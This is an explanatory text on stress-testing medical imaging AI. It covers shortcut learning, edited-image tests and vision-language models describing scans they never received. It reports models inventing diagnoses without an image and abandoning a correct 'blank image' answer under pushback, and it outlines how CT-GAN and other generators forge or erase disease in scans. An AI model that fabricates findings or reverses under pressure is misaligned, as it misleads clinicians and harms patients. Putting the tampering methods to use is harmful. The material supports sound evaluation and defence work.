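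Next, clinicians and engineers carry out a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways the device could contribute to harm and judge how severe and likely each one is. One hazard here is that a scan showing an untreated pneumothorax gets no flag and waits for hours behind flagged scans. The team then works backwards to find which patients, images or mistakes could cause that. The table shows some possible entries, including two for devices that read CT scans or write reports.

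| Source of difficulty | Situation | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Child aged six | Refuse, and leave the scan in the ordinary queue |
| Patient | Heart on the right side of the chest | Same answer as for ordinary anatomy |
| Patient | Pacemaker covering part of the lung | Flag a visible pneumothorax, and do not mistake the device's edge for one |
| Acquisition | Side view sent as a frontal view | Refuse |
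| Acquisition | Left and right swapped | Flag the pneumothorax, and warn that the side is uncertain |
| Acquisition | CT scan with missing slices | Warn that the scan is incomplete |
| Disease | Rare subtype, such as air trapped under the lung | Flag |
| Disease | Pneumothorax and pneumonia together | Flag the pneumothorax as if it were alone |
| Workflow | Knee X-ray labelled "chest" | Refuse, and alert staff that the chest X-ray may be missing |
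| Workflow | Request to compare with an earlier scan that is not there | State that there is no earlier scan, and describe only the current one |

Clinicians should write down the expected behaviour before anyone runs the test, because almost any output can seem defensible afterwards. They also need to decide how a refusal appears on screen. If the worklist shows the same empty field for a refused scan as for a scan with no finding, the radiologist can't tell them apart, and this should count as a failure.

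A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) is a benchmark of rare anatomical variants for models that answer questions about images. In one of its tests, the model must say whether anything in an image is atypical. If it says yes, a second model checks whether the explanation describes the actual variant. Without this check, a model that called every image atypical would get full marks on the rare cases.

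### Patients who already have a chest drain

Doctors often X-ray patients with a chest drain again to see whether the lung has re-expanded. A manufacturer could exclude these patients from the intended use, and then the device should refuse their scans. Our device's intended use doesn't exclude them, so it has to give the right answer in all four combinations:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
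|---|---|---|
| Drain | Flag, because air remains around the lung | Do not flag |
| No drain | Flag, because nobody has treated the patient yet | Do not flag |

The tester measures sensitivity and specificity separately for patients with and without a drain. A device that uses the drain as a shortcut will miss untreated patients and raise false alarms for patients whose lungs have healed but who still have a drain.

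In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found that a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, used chest drains, a treatment for pneumothorax, as a shortcut for detecting the condition. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set, and the AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one, compared with 0.87 overall. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated, although the network would be most useful for the other 20%.

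The direction of this result is more certain than its size. If all three figures had used the same comparison patients without a pneumothorax, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, so the comparison groups probably differed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report that 90% of the network's alarms were correct for images with a drain and 60% for images without one. Some of that gap would exist for any model, because patients with a drain are much more likely to have a pneumothorax.

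This test is hard to repeat on other collections because most of them do not record drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used a neural network to label drains in the CheXpert collection. The network had an AUROC of 0.84 on a check of 60 images, and the researchers kept only images with very high or very low scores. This selection reduces labelling errors, but it probably also removes images with a faint or partly hidden drain.

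Chest drains can also cause a performance gap between groups of patients. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a clear difference when the researchers kept the original distribution of drains in the data, but it was no longer statistically significant once they balanced the groups by whether patients had a drain. A hospital that saw only the gap between men and women might have collected more X-rays of the disadvantaged sex, which would not have stopped the model from using drains as a shortcut.

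### Subgroups that nobody listed

A catalogue contains only the situations its compilers thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for unlabelled subgroups that may affect how well a model works. They tried three ways of finding such subgroups.

In schema completion, an expert decides in advance which subgroups matter and labels them in the test set. When this was done for a model that detects hip fractures, its sensitivity was 98.1% across all 643 fractures, but 90.0% on the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% on the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Subtle fractures, which are also the ones a tired doctor is most likely to overlook, made up 6% of the total but about a third of those the model missed (roughly 4 of 12).

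In error auditing, an expert reviews the model's wrong answers and looks for something they have in common. The radiologist discovered the problem with drains this way. Auditing takes less work than labelling every subgroup, but a very rare subgroup may produce only one or two errors, which look like random mistakes.

Clustering sorts images into groups by the network's internal features, then compares the groups' error rates. Among the pneumothorax images, 17% of those in the higher-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the lower-error cluster. Someone still had to look at the images to identify the difference. The method worked less well on X-rays of arms and hands, where the clusters contained nearly equal shares of images with metal implants (29% and 26%). *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a more general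 weakness, which is that training encourages a network to ignore differences irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as small changes in how staff took the image, so its features may not separate the images that such a change affects.

An average over many diagnoses can hide a failure on one of them. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models whose performance collapses on particular findings. The researchers compared patient groups with the same mix of findings and of positive and negative cases, so that harder diagnoses in one group would not make the model look biased.

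### How many cases an entry needs

Suppose a device passes every case in a catalogue entry. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of passing n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which the probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n. The table also gives the limit when the device fails one case.

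| Cases tested | Limit with no failures | Limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If the hospital sees one such patient a day, a failure rate of 14% means about one failure a week, and a rate of 1% means about one every three months. Whether 20 cases are enough therefore depends on how often the situation occurs and how much harm a failure causes. The hazard analysis should already have estimated both.

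Entries with few cases are especially misleading in a long catalogue. Suppose there are 40 entries with 20 cases each, and the device fails 5% of the time in every entry. The chance of passing all 20 cases is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so about 14 of the 40 entries will show a perfect result. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which repeated X-rays of the same patient are not. Three hundred X-rays of 20 patients with a drain therefore give much less information than one X-ray each of 300 such patients.

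Collecting 300 cases can be difficult, because if one scan in 1,000 shows the situation, the hospital needs about 300,000 scans to find them. Testers can search archives, borrow cases from specialist centres or combine related entries, although the average for a combined group can again hide poor performance on one entry. They can also make the missing images.

### Changing one thing in an image

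An editing test changes one feature of an image and keeps the rest fixed. This avoids a problem with comparing real patients with and without a drain, where some other difference between them might explain the result. Adding a drain to a healthy person's X-ray should not change the pneumothorax score, while removing a pneumothorax but leaving the drain should lower it. For a device that reports several diseases, adding fluid around the lung should raise the score for fluid but not the one for a hernia.

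*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes an editor for building such tests, based on a diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. The user provides a text instruction and two masks. One marks the area to change, such as a pneumothorax, and the other marks what must stay the same, such as a chest drain. The editor can slightly adjust the rest of the image to avoid a visible seam around the edited area. A separate model then filters out images whose edits do not match the instruction.

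Only 1% of images in CANDID-PTX show a chest drain without a pneumothorax, so researchers made more by editing the pneumothorax out of existing images. The real test set had 16 such images, and even a perfect result on so few would be compatible with a failure rate of 17%. Editing produced 628. A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX was right on 93.3% of the ordinary test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones. It raised a false alarm on about four out of five edited images. The 17.9% figure measures only specificity for patients with a drain, so overall accuracy in a hospital wouldn't necessarily fall by 75 points.

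An image editor can cause such a result simply by leaving part of the pneumothorax visible or adding a strange texture. Pérez-García and colleagues therefore ran the same images through a second model, trained on a different dataset to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the ordinary images and 81.7% on the edited ones, so most of the edits must have been reasonably good. This is strong support but not proof, because the first model could be sensitive to an artefact that the second ignores.

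They used the same approach for COVID-19, removing the signs of disease from 2,774 X-rays while keeping each hospital's text markers and framing. A model trained on ill patients from one source and healthy patients from another scored 99.1% on the ordinary test but 5.5% on the edited images. A model trained on ill and healthy patients from the same source scored lower on the ordinary test, at 74.4%, but reached 76.0% on the edited images.

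Image-editing models also learn shortcuts from their training images. LANCE, an older method that uses text without masks, removed the drain along with the pneumothorax because the two usually occur together. It could also move the edge of the lung. After LANCE added fluid to healthy lungs, a model's outlines had an overlap score of about 80 with the correct ones, compared with 93.9 after RadEdit made the same kind of edit and 95.5 on the original images. Most of the model's apparent failure on the LANCE images therefore came from the editor. Masks prevent unwanted changes only to features the tester knows about and can mark.

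In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) edited normal X-rays to add diseases. They made six versions of each patient's X-ray, each with a different disease, and measured how four existing models' scores changed for all six diseases. In every model, adding one disease also changed the scores for the others. Even in the model least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other five diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models partly recognise general illness instead of particular diseases.

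However, the editor often added more than the requested condition. A radiologist and a trainee examined 800 edited images. They found an enlarged heart in 35 to 50% of the images for most of the other requested conditions, and in 92% of those with added fluid in the lungs. If the editor enlarges the heart while adding a hernia, a model that reports an enlarged heart is correct. The study therefore probably overestimates the shortcuts, at least for the heart. The two readers judged 93% of the images realistic, but they saw no real X-rays for comparison, so it's unclear how many real ones they would have called unrealistic.

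Cooke and colleagues then trained a model on real and edited images together. Its AUROC rose by 3 to 19% on the two collections they counted as internal, and by 1 to 11% for five of six diseases on other collections. But because each edited image had only one added disease, the new model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present. For a patient with both pneumonia and a pneumothorax, this error could be worse than the shortcut the training was meant to fix, which is a good reason to include a case with two findings in the catalogue.

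A tester can check an image editor by having it redraw an image without changing anything relevant. If the device's score changes, traces left by the editor are affecting it. Testers could also mix real and edited images and ask radiologists which findings they see. This would reveal unrequested changes, except those too faint for a person to notice.

### Vision-language models without the image

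When a file is missing or unsuitable, a device with a fixed list of outputs can only give a wrong score, but a vision-language model can also describe a scan it never received. The catalogue therefore needs entries for cases where the image or text is missing, where the two disagree, and where they have been rearranged.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, tested six models from 2024 and 2025. Removing the images from multiple-choice questions lowered GPT-5's score from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. A small drop doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw in the model, because the written case description may be enough to answer the question.

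The researchers selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, well above the 20% expected from guessing. It may have seen some of these public questions in training, or favoured common diagnoses. GPT-4o had the lowest score without the images, 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer. This was the safest behaviour, so accuracy is the wrong measure when a model should refuse.

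In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described visual details in more than 60% of their answers, and in medical cases they tended to describe disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a public chest X-ray benchmark. Without any images, it beat all the large models on the held-out questions and scored over 10% higher than radiologists. The benchmark's wording evidently contained patterns that gave away the answers.

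Comparing total scores with and without images can hide changes in individual answers. *JMed48k* (2026) sorts 2,579 Japanese exam questions into four groups for each model: right both with and without the image, right only with it, right only without it, and wrong both times. If adding the images corrects 300 of a model's answers but makes 200 others wrong, its score rises by only 100, although the images affected 500 answers.

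Tests on models released in 2026 have had mixed results. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open systems with yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Without an X-ray, Gemma 4 declined to answer every question about whether a finding was present. When the researchers sent a photograph of a cat instead, it declined 1,599 of 1,852 questions, usually giving "no chest" as the reason. Qwen3-VL, an older open model, still gave 64% of the answers it had gotten right with the X-ray when it had no image.

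*Hearsay* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and a Claude model produced diagnoses even without an image. Claude often mentioned in its explanation that the image was missing, but filled in the diagnosis field anyway. This was true of 66% of its invented diagnoses in the group of requests where the patient's described background affected the diagnoses most. If hospital software copies only the diagnosis field, the record will omit the warning, so a tester has to check every output field. Claude diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time when asked about a "skin mole", but refused every time when asked about a "skin lesion". One refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model will refuse when a doctor phrases the request differently.

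### When the image and the text disagree

A PACS may attach the wrong scan. Gu and colleagues simulated this mistake by replacing the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a different answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, so it often failed to give the answer that matched the new image. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

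*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) found that misleading text reduced accuracy far more than a misleading image did. With misleading text, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so both models must usually have followed the text when it conflicted with the image. Replacing the image while keeping the original text changed most models' accuracy only slightly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and these figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for their successors.

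Lotfinia and colleagues kept the question the same but replaced the X-ray with another patient's. If the first patient had the finding in question and the second did not, a model that had answered correctly should change its answer. Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and the medical model MedGemma 1.5 changed only 48 to 54% of their correct answers. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced sample of 200 cases, so the realistic maximum is below 100%, but the gap is still large. As a control, the researchers also swapped in X-rays from patients with the same finding status. The three models should have kept their answers, but they changed about a quarter of them.

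Another of the systems, LLaVA-Med, answered yes to every question, which would score 100% on the part of the test in which every finding was present. A model that always answers yes would also get a perfect score on a catalogue that contains only patients with a rare disease, so each entry needs similar patients without the disease.

Text can also mislead a model by presupposing a finding. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) tests this on 320 normal brain scans with a neutral request, a request to describe "any abscess", and a request about "the abscess on the left". The model is expected to report that there is no abscess. The study also puts symptoms or a doctor's suspicion before a neutral request, which is closer to an ordinary referral. Unlike the text attacks on images described earlier, this requires no bad intent, since doctors write such requests every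 day.

### Changing the order

The order of the answers in a multiple-choice question should not affect a diagnosis. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the answers to 175 questions, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0% without images but rose from 66.3% to 70.9% with them. These changes correspond to 10 and 8 questions and could be partly due to chance. The effect was clearer when they replaced all the wrong answers with irrelevant ones. GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, the level expected from guessing, so it had been using clues from the combination of answers.

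Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, tested whether order affects a model's diagnosis. They used brain MRI scans from 90 patients, half with glioblastoma (a cancer that starts in the brain) and half with a cancer that had spread to the brain. They reversed the order of the slices, or of the two diagnoses named in the request. They also removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, in which case the model should answer "UNSURE", an option the instructions allowed. The table gives the results for scans with contrast agent, then for T2 scans, which show fluid well.

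| Model | Answer changed, slices reversed | Answer changed, diagnoses reordered | Diagnosis given without tumour slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% / 14.4% | 5.6% / 11.1% | 26.7% / 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% / 21.1% | 6.7% / 11.1% | 58.9% / 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8% / 16.7% | 14.4% / 16.7% | 31.1% / 1.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23.9% / 48.9% | 59.1% / 67.8% | 76.1% / 27.8% |

GPT-5.4, the only one of the four models released in 2026, was among the most stable. Its answer changed with the order for five of the 90 patients (5.6%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 12%). However, its accuracy was only 72.2% with contrast and 52.2% on T2 scans. Stability is useful only together with accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Testers should also repeat the unaltered request several times, because some models give different answers to identical inputs,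 and testers would otherwise count those changes as effects of the order.

MedGemma's results suggest that medical training does not necessarily make a model more reliable. Naming the diagnoses in a different order changed more than half of its answers.

### Refusing when it should, and only then

A model that refuses every question would pass every missing-image test. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, therefore compared refusals with and without a real mammogram. They tested four small open models and gave each question a "None of the above" option, which was correct when the image was blank, missing or an unrelated photograph. In one task, Qwen2-VL-7B chose this option for 62.8% of real mammograms, so its refusals are weak evidence that it noticed a missing image. The models' stated confidence did not fall when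 the mammogram was replaced.

"None of the above" is an awkward way for a model to refuse, because it means that every category is wrong rather than that the model can't tell. Radiologists use BI-RADS category 0 when they need more images, so it is arguably a sensible answer to a blank image, but Nam and colleagues count it as an error. A better test would offer an option such as "no usable mammogram".

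Whether a model refuses to answer can also depend on how the image has deteriorated. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) degraded retinal photographs until they no longer supported MedGemma's answers. At that point, the model still answered 64.8% of the questions it had originally got right when noise had been added, but 16.0% when the images had been blurred. With degraded photographs of skin lesions, it answered every time.

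A scenario test should also include at least one follow-up question, because a model may abandon a correct answer when questioned. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which a model received a blank image in place of an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and correctly reported that it was empty. When the user asked "are you sure?", the model described an irregular heart rhythm in detail.

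Developers can add a separate check before a model's answer reaches the user. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), such a check blocked an answer of likely pneumonia for an unrelated image. It also blocked a confident answer about a suitable CT scan.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) paired each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and an image from another field, and trained models to decline the last three. The test covered ten fields, including chest X-rays and pathology but also documents and video. The training reduced unsupported answers from 45–88% of the unsuitable inputs to 3–18%. It also made one model refuse suitable images. Across four training runs with different random starting points, that model refused between 3.5% and 25% of them. In a hospital with 1,000 scans a day, that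 would mean 35 to 250 needless refusals daily.

The remaining errors were mostly on wrong images of the same kind, such as a chest X-ray other than the one in question. Hospitals would find these errors the hardest to notice because the answer describes a plausible scan. Comparing the patient's name and examination number in the DICOM header with those in the request would catch many of these mix-ups without relying on the model's judgement.

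## Experiments with radiologists shown manipulated images

Many hospitals rely on the radiologist to notice when a model is wrong. A radiologist can do this by recognising that an image has been altered, by making the right diagnosis without noticing the alteration, or by seeing that the model's output doesn't fit the image and overruling it. Someone who is good at one of these may fail at another. If an attacker has edited an image to replace a pneumothorax with healthy lung, the radiologist and the model may both report a normal lung, so no disagreement prompts a second look. If the attacker has only added a faint perturbation, the radiologist can overrule the model without suspecting an attack.

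### Adding and removing lung cancer

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that adds nodules to lung CT scans or removes them. Nodules are small lumps, and the larger ones may be cancer. The program uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce realistic images while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. After training, the attacker needs only the generator.

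A lung CT scan can contain more than 157 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels), which is too many for such a network to process at once. The program therefore changes one small block at a time:

- It chooses a place for a new nodule, or finds the largest existing one, and cuts out a block of tissue around it.
- It rescales the block to 32 voxels a side and blanks out a cube of 16 voxels a side in the middle. Seven eighths of the block stay visible.
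- The generator fills the hole with tissue that fits the surroundings.
- The program restores the block's original proportions, adds noise to hide the blur from rescaling, blends the edges and pastes the block back.

The two generators fill the hole in the image differently because they were trained on different examples. The researchers trained one on 169 nodules between 10 and 16 mm wide, which they turned into 11,323 examples by flipping, shifting and rotating them. It fills every hole with a large nodule. They trained the other on tissue with nodules under 3 mm, which are usually harmless, so it makes the area look healthy. To remove a cancer from an image, the program repeats the process until it finds no nodule larger than 3 mm.

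Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read the scans. In the first trial, each diagnosed 80 complete scans, spending about 10 minutes on each scan, and did not know that the researchers had altered any. The set contained 30 scans with added cancer, 30 with cancer removed, 10 with real cancer and 10 from healthy patients. The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists another 20 scans, five of each kind. Over both trials, each radiologist read 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

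| Altered scans | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added, radiologist diagnoses cancer | 99% | 60% |
| Cancer removed, radiologist calls the patient healthy | 94% | 87% |

On the authentic scans in the first trial, the radiologists detected cancer in 29 of 30 readings and raised no false alarms, so their errors on the altered scans came from the alterations rather than poor reading. They thought a third of the patients whose scans had cancer added needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist reported anything odd, which was some noise where the program had removed a nodule.

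Mirsky and colleagues also ran the altered scans through the model that won a $1 million lung cancer competition in 2017. They state that it was wrong on all of them, but their table for the first trial shows that it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans from which they had removed it. In the same table, the radiologists were wrong on 81 of 90 readings of scans with cancer removed, which is 90% rather than 94%. The paper also reports the results after the warning as 60% and 87% in one place and 70% and 90% in another. The higher figures probably include the model, since adding five model errors to each group would raise the lower figures from 9 and 13 of 15 readings to 14 and 18 of 20.

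The warning helped radiologists detect added cancers much more than removed ones. They can inspect an added nodule, but a removal leaves nothing to draw the eye in a scan with hundreds of slices. With each site counted once per reader, the radiologists recognised only 2 of 30 removals and wrongly suspected a removal at 5 of 23 untouched sites.

As a control, Mirsky and colleagues pasted ready-made nodules into healthy scans without adapting them to the surrounding tissue. One of the radiologists, who knew about the tampering, identified all ten pasted nodules as fake but also called three of ten genuine cancers fake. The researchers contrast this with their own program, which they say succeeds nearly every time, but that rate comes from radiologists who had not been warned. The fair comparison is with the program's 60% success rate after the warning. Filling in the surrounding tissue still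 seems to make the fakes harder to recognise, though by less than the researchers suggest.

### Mammograms with altered tissue

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used GANs to redraw whole mammograms. One generator made healthy breasts look cancerous, and the other made cancers disappear. The researchers also trained a cancer detector on images from the same 1,284 women. It had an AUROC of 0.82 and correctly classified 363 of 438 test images. Redrawing those 363 images changed the detector's classification of 251 (69.1%), including 42 of the 44 with cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with cancer added.

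These figures depend on both the detector and the generators. At the threshold used, the detector missed 30 of 74 real cancers, and this bias towards "no cancer" makes removals look more effective. For the 110 added cancers that did not change its output, the detector may have been robust to the attack, or the generator may have failed to draw a convincing cancer. A radiologist's diagnosis of each redrawn image would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the readers in the study judged only whether images were genuine.

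The five readers were breast imaging specialists with experience ranging from less than one year to 14 years. They labelled each image as real, not real or unsure. In the main test they saw 436 images, half of them redrawn, without knowing the proportion. They then studied 100 training examples, each showing an original, its redrawn version and the difference. After this training, they judged 440 new images.

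| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes identified, before and after training | Genuine images recognised, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

After training, the average share of fakes identified rose from 46% to 49%, but the share of genuine images recognised fell from 83% to 78%. These averages hardly support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the training "showed promise". Reader 2 caught more fakes after training mainly by becoming more suspicious of every image, and called 51% of the genuine ones fake. Only reader 3 clearly improved, catching many more fakes with almost no additional false alarms.

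Training may work better with other images. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, a study of synthetic heart scans, nine participants who had never heard of GANs did no better than guessing at first, but their accuracy later rose by about 20%.

### X-rays made with a chatbot

By 2025, people no longer needed to train a network of their own to fake an X-ray. Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues published a study in *Radiology* in March 2026 with 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, describes three phases with the same 17 radiologists from six countries:

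- They assessed the quality of 154 X-rays of various body parts and gave diagnoses, without knowing the purpose of the study. ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o, had made 77 of the images.
- The researchers revealed that some images were synthetic, and the radiologists sorted them into real and fake. Their mean accuracy was 75%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 81%.
- They did the same with 110 chest X-rays, 55 of them from RoentGen, a specialised image generator. Their mean accuracy was 70%.

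News reports often quote a figure of 41% from this study, which is the share of radiologists (7 of 17) who mentioned in the first phase that the set contained AI-generated X-rays. They did so "spontaneously" in the sense that the researchers had asked whether they noticed anything unusual, without hinting at AI, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many fakes those seven could have identified. With so few readers, its 95% interval runs from about 22% to 64%.

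The mean accuracy also doesn't separate missed fakes from genuine X-rays called fake. In *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, Hall (2026) reports Tordjman as saying that one in five synthetic X-rays went undetected. If the radiologists caught about 80% of the fakes and were right on 75% of all images, they must have called roughly 30% of the genuine X-rays fake.

RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the society that publishes *Radiology*, reports that individual radiologists' accuracy on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, but bone and joint specialists did better. The most common clue was overly smooth bone, followed by uniform noise and odd soft tissue. A newer generator may not leave the same traces.

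Tordjman and colleagues also gave the sorting task to four multimodal models released in 2024 or 2025. On the ChatGPT images, GPT-4o was right 85.1% of the time, GPT-5 82.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 59.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.5%. With 154 images, the Gemini result is compatible with guessing, which would give 50%. GPT-4o had made the fakes in that set, and its accuracy fell to 75.5% on the images from RoentGen, so a hospital should not expect a general-purpose model to recognise images from an unfamiliar generator.

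### Editing a real X-ray

An X-ray generated from scratch doesn't show a real person's body, so comparing it with a patient's earlier images may expose it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, also tested fakes made from a real X-ray. They used two newer generators, gpt-image-2 and Gemini 3 Pro's image model, to produce chest X-rays with one of four conditions: pneumothorax, pneumonia, an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung. They gave the generator either a text description alone or the text with a normal X-ray to which it had to add the disease.

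Four radiologists judged 1,280 synthetic and 320 genuine X-rays, all meant to show disease. They knew the patient's age, sex and reported finding, but not the share of fakes. They detected 56.1% of the X-rays made from text alone and 34.0% of the edited ones, and recognised 92.4% of the genuine images as real. Synthetic pneumothoraces were the easiest to detect, perhaps because generators still render the thin edge of a collapsed lung poorly.

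Overall, the radiologists detected 45% of the synthetic images, compared with about 80% in Tordjman and colleagues' study. Better generators are one likely reason, but the readers, diseases and proportions of fakes also differed. Results also depend on the kind of image. In a study reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, radiologists identified 91% of synthetic X-rays but only 70% of synthetic CT images. In *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts*, 15 specialists shown equal numbers of real and fake knee X-rays classified 61% correctly.

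Anyone could edit their own normal X-ray to show a disease and submit it in a fraudulent insurance claim. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to catch a substituted X-ray because it would show a different body. An edited X-ray can keep much of the claimant's own anatomy, which weakens that check.

### Overruling the model

None of these experiments measured how well radiologists overrule a wrong model. Mirsky and colleagues tested the radiologists and the model separately, and Zhou and colleagues did not ask for diagnoses. Some studies, such as *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, which had five radiologists, test detection and diagnosis as separate tasks, but they do not measure how a model influences the radiologist.

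Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert could easily catch an attack that uses imperceptible changes, because the model's answer would contradict what the image plainly shows. This is plausible for an obvious pneumothorax but less convincing for a faint one, where an unsure radiologist may accept the model's answer. The argument also fails if the model's output determines which scans the radiologist reads first.

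To test whether a model's wrong outputs mislead radiologists, researchers could show the same radiologists perturbed X-rays in which the disease is still visible. The radiologists would read each X-ray three times, several weeks apart: without a model, with a correct output and with a wrong output. If they diagnose 90 of 100 patients correctly on their own but only 70 with the wrong output, the model has misled them about at least 20 patients. The correct outputs are needed as a control because a radiologist who always ignores the model would get a perfect score for resisting wrong outputs.

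### How the experiments differ from hospital work

Even thousands of judgements from a few people are much weaker evidence about radiologists in general than about those few. Mirsky and colleagues argue that more readers would probably not change their results, because their three radiologists agreed closely with one another. However, the three agreed about what the scans appeared to show, which is weak evidence about how well other radiologists would recognise tampering after a warning. The 60% figure also comes from only 15 readings.

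The share of fakes also affects how readers behave. In one of Zhou and colleagues' sessions, all 100 mammograms were genuine, but the readers weren't told. Three of the five called between 40% and 47% of them fake. One of the three, reader 4, recognised only 60% of the genuine images in that session but 94% of those in the next, when half the images were fakes. Readers who expect fakes evidently mistake some genuine images for them, and having actual fakes for comparison may help.

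In Wang and colleagues' study, readers saw four synthetic X-rays for every genuine one, and 96% of their "synthetic" verdicts were correct. If only one X-ray in 1,000 were synthetic and the readers performed equally well, fewer than 1 in 100 of those verdicts would be correct because, as with automatic detectors, false alarms would far outnumber detected fakes. In practice, the readers would probably become less suspicious, raising fewer false alarms but missing more fakes.

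Hospital radiologists can often look at a patient's earlier scans, which the readers in these experiments could not do. If a CT scan from last month shows a 14 mm nodule and today's shows none, a careful reader will want an explanation. Wang and colleagues found indirect evidence that comparison helps. They took edited X-rays that a reader had missed and showed each one next to a genuine X-ray with the same disease. The reader picked out the fake 79% of the time for one generator and 84% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The genuine X-ray came from a different patient, so the experiment does not show how much the patient's own earlier scans would help.

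Comparing a scan with earlier ones is a limited safeguard because many patients have no earlier scans, and an intruder who can change today's scan in the PACS may also be able to change last year's. Mirsky and colleagues also found that they could control the size of an added nodule, which would let an attacker make it grow from one scan to the next, as a real cancer might.

### Signatures and watermarks

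Since people are unreliable at recognising fakes, several of these studies recommend recording where an image came from. The strongest method is a digital signature made at acquisition. The scanner calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key stored in the machine. The viewing software then recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one pixel has changed.

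A valid signature proves that a machine with the signing key signed the file and that the signed parts have not changed since. It therefore protects against CT-GAN and against faint perturbations added in the PACS, however well they fool a radiologist. It does not protect against errors or tampering before signing, such as a technician selecting the wrong patient or malware on the scanner's computer, or against forgeries signed with a stolen key.

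The viewing software and the model must both check the signature, or an attacker can alter the copy sent to the one that doesn't. Hospitals also change files for good reasons, such as compressing them or removing names for research, and each permitted change needs a new signature that refers to the old one. Images from older machines have no signature, so a missing one doesn't prove forgery. Some PACS vendors offered DICOM's optional signatures in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital use them. RSNA reports that the 2026 study recommends linking the signature to the technologist who took the image, which would also record who was responsible.

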